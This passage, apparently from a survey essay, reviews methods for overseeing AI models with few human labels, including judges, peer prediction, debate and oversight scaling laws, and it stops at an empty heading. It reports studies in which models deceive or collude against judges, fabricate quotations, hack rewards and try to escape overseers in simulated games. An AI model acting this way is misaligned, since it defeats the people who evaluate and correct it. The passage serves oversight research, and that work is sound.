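CODA measures uncertainty by *entropy*, $H$, which is zero when one model is certainly the best and largest when all are equally likely to be. If $P$ is the current set of probabilities, $P^{c}$ is what it would become after label $c$, and $\pi(c\mid x)$ is the estimated chance that item $x$ has that label, the expected gain is

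$$\text{gain}(x) = H(P) - \sum_c \pi(c\mid x)\,H(P^{c}).$$

For example, if two models are equally likely to be the best, the entropy is 1 bit. A label that would move the odds to 80:20 in favour of either model would reduce the entropy to 0.72 bits, an information gain of 0.28 bits.

Kay and colleagues tested CODA on 26 image and language classification tasks. CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half the cases, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. Earlier methods often needed hundreds or thousands of labels. CODA outperformed them all on 18 of the 26 tasks.

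Fifty labels are therefore often enough to choose a model, but a user can't be sure in advance whether that will be true of their task. The provisional answers are also a risk, because if most models in the pool share a mistake, those models start with an advantage that the human labels have to overcome.

### Correcting many AI judgements with a few human ones

Choosing a model doesn't show how good it is. Another model could judge all 1,000 of its answers, but the judge's errors may distort the result. Suppose a judge gets 80 out of 100 two-option questions right, and marks a model's answer as correct when it matches its own. One model gets the same 80 right and 5 others, and a second gets the same 80 right and 15 others. Their true scores are 85% and 95%, but the judge gives them 95% and 85%, because it marks an answer as wrong whenever the model is right and the judge isn't. Dorner, Nastl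 and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that such a judge always reverses the ranking when the models get every question right that it does.

*Prediction-powered inference*, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a few human labels to estimate the judge's bias and subtract it. Let $\tilde{s}$ be 1 if the judge accepts an answer and 0 if not, and let $s$ be the expert's verdict on the same scale. With $N$ answers that only the judge has marked and $n$ that both have marked, the estimated accuracy is

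$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\tilde{s}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(s_j-\tilde{s}_j).$$

Suppose the judge accepts 84% of the 950 answers that the expert hasn't seen. On the 50 that both have marked, the judge accepts 41 and the expert 37, so the judge's acceptance rate is 8 points too high. Subtracting those 8 points from 84% gives a corrected estimate of 76%.

The method reduces uncertainty if the judge's verdicts correlate with the expert's. If the two disagree on 6 of the 50 answers, the 95% interval around the estimate is ±9.6 points, compared with ±12.2 for the expert's 50 verdicts alone. Mixing the corrected estimate with the plain human average, in the proportions that minimize variance, narrows the interval to ±9.2 points, as if the expert had labelled about 87 answers instead of 50.

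For yes-or-no scores, Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method does better than this mixture, unless it makes further assumptions about the data. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, it multiplies the effective number of labels by at most

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. They then show that $\rho^2$ is at most one half if the judge's verdicts are right at least half the time but no more often than the model's answers are. Such a judge can at most halve the number of labels needed, however many answers it marks.

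To see why, consider a judge that accepts every answer. If the model is right 90% of the time, so is this judge, but its verdicts are useless. Other judges with 90% accuracy can be informative, but their benefit is limited. For example, a judge that rejects all 10 wrong answers out of 100, along with 10 right ones, multiplies the effective number of labels by only 1.8.

Better judges can save more labels. If the judge makes a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$, so a judge with a tenth of the model's error rate could in principle make each label worth 20. A judge is most likely to be this much more accurate than the model when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. The actual gain can fall well short of the limit. In the example with 50 labels, the judge made about half as many mistakes as the model, so the limit was a factor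 of about four, but the actual gain was less than two.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible savings in human labels on real data. On MMLU, with yes-or-no verdicts, the savings factor stayed below two except when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot comparisons, the factor came close to two for some models with GPT-4 as the judge, but never reached it. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its verdicts raised the factor a little, and it slightly exceeded two for a model about 5% less accurate than the judge.

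Methods that estimate accuracy from agreement avoid this limit only by assuming that models err independently. Prediction-powered inference doesn't require that assumption, but it does require human labels on a random sample of items. Choosing items to label because two models disagreed on them would give a misleading estimate of the judge's bias.

Weighting each label in inverse proportion to its chance of being chosen can correct for uneven sampling, but Kay and colleagues report that methods based on such weights are unreliable until they have many labels. Another option is to model the judge's errors directly. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's hit and false-alarm rates into the estimate and allows these rates to differ between kinds of output.

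### Labels that only rule an answer out

Sometimes no available expert knows the right answer, but several can each rule out a wrong one. A cardiologist may be sure that a patient doesn't have heart disease without knowing what the patient does have. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from labels that only rule out wrong answers.

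Suppose each question has $K$ options, and each label rules out one wrong option chosen at random. A model with accuracy $A$ never picks the excluded option when it is right. When it is wrong, it has picked one of the $K-1$ wrong options, and the chance that this is the excluded one is $1/(K-1)$. The rate $r$ at which it picks excluded options is therefore $(1-A)/(K-1)$, which gives

$$A = 1-(K-1)\,r.$$

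If a model picks the excluded option on 10% of four-option questions, its accuracy is $1-3\times0.1=70\%$.

The formula works only if every wrong option is equally likely to be excluded. Yin and colleagues ensure this by picking an option at random for each question and asking the specialist for that option whether it is correct. A "no" rules the option out, and a "yes" provides an ordinary label. Specialists can't be left to choose which options to exclude. If they always excluded the most tempting wrong option, the 70% model might pick that option on all of the 30% of questions it gets wrong, and the formula would give it an accuracy of 10%.

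An exclusion carries less information than an ordinary label. Matching the precision of $n$ ordinary labels takes

$$\left(1+\frac{K-2}{A}\right)n$$

exclusions. For an 80% accurate model on four-option questions, 50 ordinary labels are worth 175 exclusions. With 16 options and 20% accuracy, one ordinary label is worth 71 exclusions. When both kinds are available, Yin and colleagues compute an estimate from each and average the two, giving more weight to the more precise one.

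Adding exclusions to 300 ordinary labels on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions, lowered the standard error of GPT-5 nano's estimated accuracy from about 2.4 to 1.8 points. The combined estimate averaged 77.97% over three runs, the same as the model's accuracy on the full set. Estimates from 300 exclusions alone varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12.5 points between runs. On a set of medical abstracts, adding exclusions reduced the standard error from 0.96 to 0.73 points.

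No specialists took part in these experiments. The researchers generated the exclusions from known answers, so the labels were always correct. If specialists ruled out the right answer in 2% of their exclusions, the formula would estimate an 80% accurate model's accuracy at about 76% with four options and 56% with 16. The method is therefore risky for problems with many specialties, where it seems most useful.

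Yin and colleagues also used exclusions to guide software that searches for better ways to organise AI agents. The resulting designs did better than hand-made ones on science questions, maths problems and medical abstracts. The researchers ran each search with each of two scores, the rate of avoiding excluded options and the accuracy calculated from that rate, and reported the better result. Since both scores rank designs in the same order, this is close to reporting the better of two attempts at the same search.

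### Learning weights as questions arrive

So far, the expert has had all 1,000 questions at the start. If they arrive one at a time, someone has to decide on each occasion whether to ask the expert. The theory of *prediction with expert advice*, in which the "experts" are the models, covers this case. Each model starts with a weight of 1. To answer a question, the aggregator picks a model at random in proportion to its weight and uses that model's answer. When the true answer arrives, each weight changes by

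$$w_i \leftarrow w_i\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_i},$$

where $\ell_i$ is 1 if model $i$ was wrong and 0 if it was right. The number $\eta$ sets how fast the weights change. At $\eta=0.69$, each mistake halves a model's weight.

*Regret* is the number of extra mistakes compared with the best single model in hindsight. If every true answer arrives, the expected regret over $n$ questions with $M$ models is at most of order $\sqrt{n\ln M}$, according to the textbook *Prediction, Learning, and Games*. With the best choice of $\eta$, the bound is about 28 extra mistakes for five models and 1,000 questions. The guarantee does not assume independence, and it holds even if someone chose the questions to make the method fail.

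Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz (2005), in *Minimizing regret with label efficient prediction*, studied what happens when labels are limited to $m$ questions. Their method asks for a label at random, with probability $m/n$ each time, and changes the weights only after a label arrives. To make up for the missing labels, it multiplies each loss by $n/m$, so with 50 labels for 1,000 questions, one observed mistake counts as 20. The expected regret is then at most

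$$n\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{m}}.$$

For five models, 1,000 questions and 50 labels, this allows 254 extra mistakes, or 25 percentage points, which is almost no guarantee. Getting within 5 points would take about 1,300 labels. The regret per question doesn't depend on the number of questions, so the same 1,300 labels would be enough for a million of them. Going from five models to 100 would only raise the number of labels needed to about 3,700. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no method can offer a much better guarantee for the worst case.

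The guarantee can improve if the expert answers before the aggregator does, because the aggregator can then use the expert's answer for that question as well as learn from it. *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024) proves a bound for this case. With five models and 200 labels for 1,000 questions, it allows about 80 extra mistakes, compared with about 127 under the original bound.

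Most question streams are easier than the worst case. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents a method that requests labels mainly when the weighted models lack a consensus, yet keeps the worst-case guarantee. In simulations with 225 predictors and 50,000 rounds, the method used far fewer than 50,000 labels, and its regret was only slightly higher than with a label every round.

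### Asking when plausible models disagree

A low average number of mistakes is not enough if one of them is disastrous. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed a rule for agents that learn to imitate a particular person. The agent keeps a set of models of that person and updates each model's probability whenever the person makes a decision. At each step it considers only the most plausible models. It takes each action with the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it, and asks the person with the remaining probability.

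For example, suppose three plausible models assign probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 to the person approving a payment, and the remaining probability to refusal. The lowest probabilities are 0.6 for approving and 0.1 for refusing, so the agent approves with probability 0.6, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.3. If any plausible model assigned approval a probability of zero, the agent would never approve the payment without asking.

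Cohen and colleagues prove that the probability of asking the person falls towards zero as the agent learns. They also prove that events that would be very unlikely if the person were acting remain unlikely when the agent acts, provided the correct model stays in the plausible set, which it does with high probability if the set is large enough. The agent never has to restart or make a fatal mistake in order to learn, whereas earlier theory of imitation allowed both.

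They illustrated the rule with an imaginary travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients, who leave if the choices stop matching their tastes. The imitator started with about half a million possible models of the travel agent. Over 32,768 steps it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left in any of 20 runs. A client wanted a recommendation on only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of the clients' requests.

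The proven guarantees are much weaker than this result. For the settings in the example, the theorem limits the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking to about $10^{50}$, which is too large to be a useful limit. The proof also requires one of the models to be exactly right about the person. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic in many cases and that they can't offer general advice on how large the plausible set should be.

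### Escalating when confidence is low

A simpler approach is to accept an AI judgement when its confidence is above a threshold and otherwise *escalate* the item to a stronger model or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) uses human labels to set the threshold. The method starts with the highest threshold and measures how often the AI judge disagrees with people on the labelled items it would accept. It then computes an upper limit on the true disagreement rate, allowing for chance, and lowers the threshold until this limit would exceed the disagreement rate the user allows. If the user asks for 90% agreement, the accepted judgements will meet that target with a chosen probability, such as 90%, as long as new items resemble the labelled ones.

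One test of this method used pairs of summaries, 500 human labels and a target of 90% agreement. A cascade of three models, from the cheap Mistral 7B to GPT-4 Turbo, judged 55.7% of the pairs and left the rest unjudged. It met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 trials. Accepting GPT-4's judgment whenever it reported at least 90% confidence met the target in 42% of trials.

Much of the benefit came from a better measure of confidence. Jung and colleagues prompted each judge five times, each time with examples of a different annotator's preferences, and averaged the resulting probabilities. For GPT-4, this roughly halved the gap between stated confidence and actual agreement.

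A budget of 50 labels allows much less. To guarantee 90% agreement with 90% probability, people must label at least 22 items above the threshold, and the judge must agree with them on all of these. One disagreement raises the requirement to 38 items, and two raise it to 52, which is over the budget. Escalation can also distort comparisons between models. Dorner and colleagues warn that if a judge leaves more cases unjudged for some models than for others, the remaining cases are no longer a fair sample.

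Escalation saves more human work when a model is less confident in its wrong answers. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured this for 16 AI agent systems on 750 clinical audits, such as deciding whether a patient had developed kidney injury after a scan. They chose the review policy that needed the least human work on one set of cases and tested it on others. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet's.

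### Dividing the work between people and AI

AI can also help the person who receives a difficult case. In Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study, people were less accurate than the model overall (their majority verdict was right on 80.6% of all sentences) but more accurate on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident. The researchers then tested nine ways of showing the model's work to people checking those sentences.

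Showing people the web pages and quotations that the model had found, without its reasoning or verdict, was the only kind of help that clearly worked. It raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the model's own verdict was right, this evidence raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it was wrong, they did no worse than without help. Adding the model's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to around 85% when the model was right but lowered it when the model was wrong, so there was no clear overall benefit. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the same risk, that a persuasive explanation may lead raters to defer to the AI.

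When a larger group of raters saw only the evidence, their majority verdict was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Overall accuracy rose to 91.3% when these verdicts replaced the model's, compared with 89.3% when people had no help. Each sentence needed several ratings, so this took well over a thousand human judgements.

In a later round, after raters from the same group had practiced more, people working alone were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%. The evidence no longer helped them on the difficult sentences, and showing them the model's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them significantly less accurate. A team that divides work this way would therefore need to keep testing whether the model's help still improves accuracy. Dividing the work this way also isn't reliable everywhere, as Shi and colleagues' results showed.

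### Mistakes that nobody asks about

Methods that send the expert only cases where the models disagree or have low confidence will miss cases where every model confidently gives the same wrong answer. Such cases could be common, since about one in eleven of the unanimous verdicts from Kohli's nine judges was wrong.

The theoretical guarantees don't protect against mistakes that every model makes. Regret compares the aggregator with the best model in the pool, so these mistakes don't add to it. Cohen and colleagues' rule stops requesting human feedback once the plausible models agree, which is safe only if one of them is correct.

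Checking a small random sample of the unanimous answers can show that models sometimes agree on a wrong answer, but it will miss most of these mistakes. Suppose the five models agree on 600 of the 1,000 questions and are wrong on 9% of those, which makes 54 shared mistakes. If the expert checks 20 of the 600, there is an 85% chance of finding at least one mistake, but on average the expert will find about two and miss the other 52.

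Audits are therefore better at measuring shared mistakes than at correcting them. Suppose the aggregator is right on only 55% of the 400 questions that divide the models. If the goal is to correct as many answers as possible, all 50 labels should go to those questions, where they would fix about 22 mistakes. The same 50 labels would fix only four or five among the unanimous answers. If the goal is to estimate overall accuracy as precisely as possible, about 23 of the 50 should go to unanimous answers. Setting aside 10 or 20 labels for audits would mean four to seven fewer corrections, which seems worthwhile to find out whether the pool's agreement can be trusted.

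Audits can also show where to look next. If both mistakes concern tax law, the expert can check the other tax questions. Similarly, an agent that imitates a person could ask that person with a small fixed probability even when its models agree. If the person then does something to which every model gave a very low probability, all of the models are probably wrong.

Rare mistakes are much harder to find by auditing unanimous answers. If 20 audited answers are all correct, the error rate among unanimous answers could still be as high as 14%. Showing with 95% confidence that it is below 1% would take about 300 audits without a mistake. Audits also depend on the expert recognising wrong answers, which becomes less certain as the models become more capable than the people checking them.

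## Can a weak judge get the truth out of stronger models?

Suppose the expert can't answer 100 of the 1,000 questions, but the five models can. A larger label budget wouldn't help with those questions, and a model can score well on them with an answer that only looks right. This can happen without the model intending to deceive. If training rewards whatever the expert approves of, it also rewards habits that win approval for wrong answers, such as sounding certain. The expert is then a weak judge of models that know more and may be rewarded for misleading answers.

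*Peer prediction* rewards a model when its answer helps to predict what another model will say, so the judge doesn't have to decide which answer is right. In debate and critique, the judge still decides, but another model can point out mistakes first.

### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Honest restaurant reviews help predict what the next customer will say, unlike invented ones. In 2005 Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser used this fact to design payments that encourage honest reviews when nobody can check them. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied the idea to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*.

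Each round involves three models. A *source* and a *target* both answer the same question. A third model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely the target was to give the answer it gave, once without seeing the source's answer and once after reading it. (The paper calls this model the "expert", although it can be tiny.) The source's score is

$$\log P(\text{target's answer}\mid\text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer}).$$

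Suppose the target answered C, and the predictor gave C a probability of 0.25 before reading the source's answer and 0.5 afterwards. The source scores $\log(0.5/0.25)$, or about 0.69. If the source's answer had instead lowered the probability to 0.1, the source would have scored about −0.92. Every model serves as the source for every other model, and its total score determines its rank.

The predictor only needs to predict one answer better after reading another, so it doesn't need to know the right answer. Better-informed models should score higher because someone who can solve a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who can't solve it can't predict the solution.

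Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, meaning no model can raise its expected score by lying if all the others are honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium gives any model a higher expected score. The expected score equals the *mutual information* between two answers, a measure of how much one reveals about the other, and a model can't add information to its answer by distorting it. The proof assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all the participants and predictors start with the same beliefs about how likely each combination of answers is.

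### What the theorem leaves open

Honesty is the best-paid equilibrium, but it can tie with a dishonest one. Take two models that answer yes-or-no questions, with both answers equally common. Each would be right 80% of the time if it were honest, and they err independently, so their honest answers match on 68% of questions. The average score is then

$$0.68\log\frac{0.68}{0.5} + 0.32\log\frac{0.32}{0.5} \approx 0.066.$$

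If one model reverses all its answers while the other stays honest, its average score falls to −0.205. But if both reverse every answer, they still match on 68% of questions and earn 0.066 each. A few human labels would expose the reversal, as with weights estimated from agreement, but only on questions that someone can label.

Falsehoods that the models share are harder to deal with, because "honest" in the theorem means reporting what the model would conclude for itself, whether or not that is true. If the same two models shared enough misconceptions to give matching answers on 90% of questions, their average score would rise to 0.368, although neither would be more accurate. Peer prediction therefore can't correct the correlated errors that limit voting, and it may reward them.

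Models could also coordinate on something other than the truth. Alice Gao, James Wright and Kevin Leyton-Brown showed in 2016 that people can defeat peer-prediction payments by coordinating on something easy to observe, such as the length of an essay. They found that comparing a random share of reports with a trusted evaluator's gives people stronger incentives to report honestly than many peer-prediction schemes do, and needs less trusted evaluation. But this works only on questions where the evaluator can recognise a right answer.

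The assumption of a shared prior is plainly false for models from different developers. A second theorem drops this assumption and shows that honesty is still close to an equilibrium if the pool contains enough participants and predictors drawn from the same population. For four-option questions, the formula requires about 720 participants and 720 predictors to keep the gain from lying, with 95% probability, below a tenth of the limit on how much beliefs can vary. The main training experiment used four participants and one predictor, so the theorem does not support its results.

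### Peer prediction in practice

For that experiment, Qiu and colleagues took 37,079 questions from 85 fields and removed the answer options, so that models had to write out their reasoning. They damaged an 8-billion-parameter (8B) Llama model by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers, then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. The predictor was SmolLM, which has only 0.135B parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than training on quality ratings from either SmolLM or a 7B model. But three of the four copies of Llama in the pool had instructions to be honest, so most of the answers available for training were honest.

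In another test, Llama models with 8B, 70B and 405B parameters answered the questions, and larger models generally got higher scores. When models deliberately gave convincing false answers, AI judges that rated the answers directly did worse than chance against models 5 to 20 times their size. Surprisingly, peer prediction did better as the size gap grew, and it still worked when the participants were more than 100 times larger than the predictor.

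Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable predictor can work out the target's answer alone, so the source's answer hardly matters. A weak predictor has to rely on the source, and a misleading answer therefore costs the source more. This would account for scores that carry little information when the predictor is strong, but not for scores that point the wrong way. The correlations between scores and correctness, for participants with 0.5B to 8B parameters, include both:

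| Size of predictor or judge | Peer prediction | Direct rating by an AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Someone with the 7B model would have done best to ask it for ratings. The advantage of a wide gap also varied. When an honest and a deceptive copy of a 7B Qwen model answered the same questions, a 0.5B predictor scored the honest copy higher on 80% of them, but a 3B predictor did so on only 44%.

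Peer prediction also worked much better in some subjects than in others. The correlation between average scores and accuracy was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. In a pool of four models with a 7B predictor, deceptive models scored higher than honest ones once they made up half the pool. With a 0.36B predictor, honest models still scored higher at that point, but results were mixed when three of the four were deceptive. The theorem doesn't cover such collusion, because it applies only to one model deviating at a time.

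The researchers recommend choosing a predictor by testing several on a small set of tasks with known answers. That seems essential given these results, so the method does need some labels.

### The argument for debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate*, in which two equally capable models argue and a judge picks the winner. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie, so that training models to win would also train them to be truthful.

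To see why this might help a weak judge, suppose two models give different sums for a million numbers, which the judge has no time to add up. The dishonest model has to give a sum for each half of the list. If its total is wrong, at least one of those two sums is also wrong, and the honest model identifies which. They split that half again, and after 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can look up to find out which model lied.

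Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, prove a general version of this result. If a calculation takes $s$ basic operations, the judge needs to inspect at most $\log_2 s+3$ bits of a suitably designed debate, or about 23 bits for a million operations. Debate is therefore attractive when human labels are scarce, since a person could settle a very large question by inspecting very little of the debate.

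The proof assumes ideal debaters. In practice, a dishonest model might make an argument so long and tangled that its opponent can recognize the conclusion as false but can't find the bad step. This problem is known as *obfuscated arguments*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposes a partial remedy. One model breaks its claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates the probability that each is true, so it doesn't have to identify the false one. Both this method and the original form of debate still depend on the judge answering the last small question correctly.

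### Hidden evidence and visible answers

The results that made debate look promising came from reading tests. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues hid a passage from the judges and let the debaters quote from it. AI judges were right 76% of the time and people 88%, compared with 48% and 60% without help. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were stronger, but the opposite happened in *consultancy*, where a lone adviser argues for one answer, often an assigned one. According to *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by a researcher in the field, part of this difference came from an AI judge that accepted the adviser's answer about 90% of the time.

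*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found the same contrast with a better-calibrated judge. Training models to win debates made the judge more accurate, but training lone advisers to persuade did not. However, Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that when the judge could see all the evidence, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer directly. Much of the earlier benefit may have come from debaters showing the judge relevant quotations.

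A weak judge usually has a different problem. They can see the whole proof or program but can't tell whether it works. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this case. A strong model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, a critic agreed or disagreed with each answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. For comparison, the judge also assessed the same answers without a critic, seeing only a defence from the model that wrote them. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

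| Stronger model | Judge | Gain from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 7.3 or 14.0 points, depending on the prompt |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 1.4 points (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

Critics helped mainly by stopping judges from accepting wrong answers. In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often. In those pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the other two, critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but one can easily use 50 labelled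 answers to measure whether a critic is better than the judge before relying on it.

Further rounds of argument made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave nearly all the benefit. This suggests that much of debate's value to a judge comes from critique, an older and simpler method. Elasky and colleagues note earlier evidence that AI critiques help people find flaws in summaries and programs, although the critics also report problems that don't exist. Larger models are better critics, but their own work is harder to criticise, so using larger models doesn't necessarily make judging easier.

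Very weak judges may also struggle to follow an argument between two strong models. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had the two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. On average, the weakest of three judges did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, while the other two did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. This comparison used only one pair of strong models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Cooperation also removes the incentive to expose a partner's mistake, which would matter if both models favored the same false answer.

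### People and AI models as judges of the same debates

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about ten unfamiliar technologies, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over each pair for three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Across all conditions, 507 people took part. About half started with a false general belief about the topic, so the researchers could test whether debate corrected it.

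| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma were statistically significant. A lone adviser didn't help people (51.3% before and 48.8% after). These results support debate, but less strongly than the 16-point gain suggests. The people who read debates started below the 50% expected from guessing, so some of the rise may be a return to chance. They finished 9 points ahead of those with a lone adviser, but with about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, that difference could easily be luck.

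People's confidence was a useful guide to which judgements to trust. Across the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of judgements after the debate were right. Of the 27.6% made with a reported confidence of at least 85 out of 100, 75.0% were right. Combining judges also helped. When groups of people voted after reading a debate, with more weight given to more confident voters, their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Going from three AI judges to seven brought no significant improvement.

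The AI judges in the table were not instructed to hold false beliefs. When the researchers did instruct AI judges to hold one, debate rarely changed their verdicts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy improved the most, from 3.5% to 20.2%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 16.7% to 5.6%. These judges were following an instruction, so they may be a poor model of a person who is mistaken.

### Training models through debate

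The 2018 proposal was to train models on debates. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, did this at Google DeepMind with competition-style maths problems. A model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class solved each problem in one role and criticised the solution in another. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which never saw the correct answer. The solver's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

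Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. Training the solver directly on correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed 45% of the gap that remained without one. Later in training, accuracy stayed near its peak with a critic but fell without one, because the solver learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted. This stability matters more than the two points of peak accuracy, because nobody can tell when to stop training if the correct answers aren't available.

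The critic learned to exploit the judge as well. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. A limit of at most 150 words fixed this, but it also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors. When facing a deliberately weakened judge, the critic made up quotations, and the judge often accepted them. Letting the solver reply helped the weakened judge but made no difference to the normal one. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably lead players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the players. They also warn that persuasion may be harder to resist in fields where correctness is less clear than in maths.

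### Learning from weak labels

A different approach is to train the strong model directly on the weak judge's labels and hope that it does better than its teacher. Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tried this in 2023, under the name *weak-to-strong generalisation*. They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the strong model recovered:

$$\frac{\text{strong model trained on weak labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model trained on true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}.$$

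If the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time, and the strong model is right 75% of the time after training on the supervisor's labels and 90% after training on true ones, the strong model has recovered half of the gap between 60% and 90%. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model reached roughly the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks when the training also gave weight to GPT-4's own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer.

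The method works because the strong model already has most of the skill, so the labels only have to show it which task to do. The model can ignore random mistakes in the labels because they are hard to learn, but it will learn systematic ones. Burns and colleagues point out that human mistakes may be especially easy for a strong model to imitate.

This limits the benefit of an ensemble of weak supervisors. Voting mainly removes scattered mistakes, many of which the strong model would have ignored anyway. The mistakes that remain are shared by the supervisors and are more likely to follow a pattern. An ensemble should therefore help most when its members fail for different reasons. In 2025, Hao Lang, Fei Huang and Yongbin Li had several weak models read a debate between strong ones before producing labels, and reported better results on Burns and colleagues' language tasks.

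### When the capability gap widens

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight changes as the overseen model becomes more capable than its overseer. They had pairs of models play four games in which one model was the overseer and the other tried to get past it. They gave each model an *Elo* rating in each role, like a chess player's, and plotted these ratings against its general rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. They assumed that skill in a role is flat below some level of general ability, then rises in a straight line, then levels off.

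They then used the fitted lines to estimate the overseer's chance of success against a model 400 points stronger. (In chess, a player rated 400 points lower can expect to win about one game in 11.) The estimates allow for *nested* oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees an even stronger one. Each step is easier because the gap is smaller, but nested oversight works only if every step succeeds.

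| Game | Overseer's task | Estimated success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater defending the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot hidden malicious behaviour in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

At this gap, the judge gains almost nothing from the debate. Debate looks like the best method here only because a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. The success rates generally fell further as the gap widened. More encouragingly, judges improved as their general ability rose, while more capable debaters were no more successful against them, perhaps because each debater's skill offsets the other's.

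These are extrapolations from simple games between models instructed to misbehave, so the exact percentages deserve little trust. The gap between judge and model may also be the wrong thing to measure. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths, using AI judges' approval as the reward. Across 12 combinations, judges that were initially better at telling right answers from wrong ones were eventually fooled less deeply (correlation −0.69). The correlation with the gap was weaker (−0.30) and could be chance. In one planned comparison, the judge with the larger lead over its model was fooled 3.5 times sooner.

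Twelve combinations were too few to distinguish between the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model in training, so the study provides little evidence about judges far weaker than the models they oversee. Its results do suggest that measuring a judge's accuracy on labelled answers is more informative than comparing model sizes.

### Judges who already trust the model

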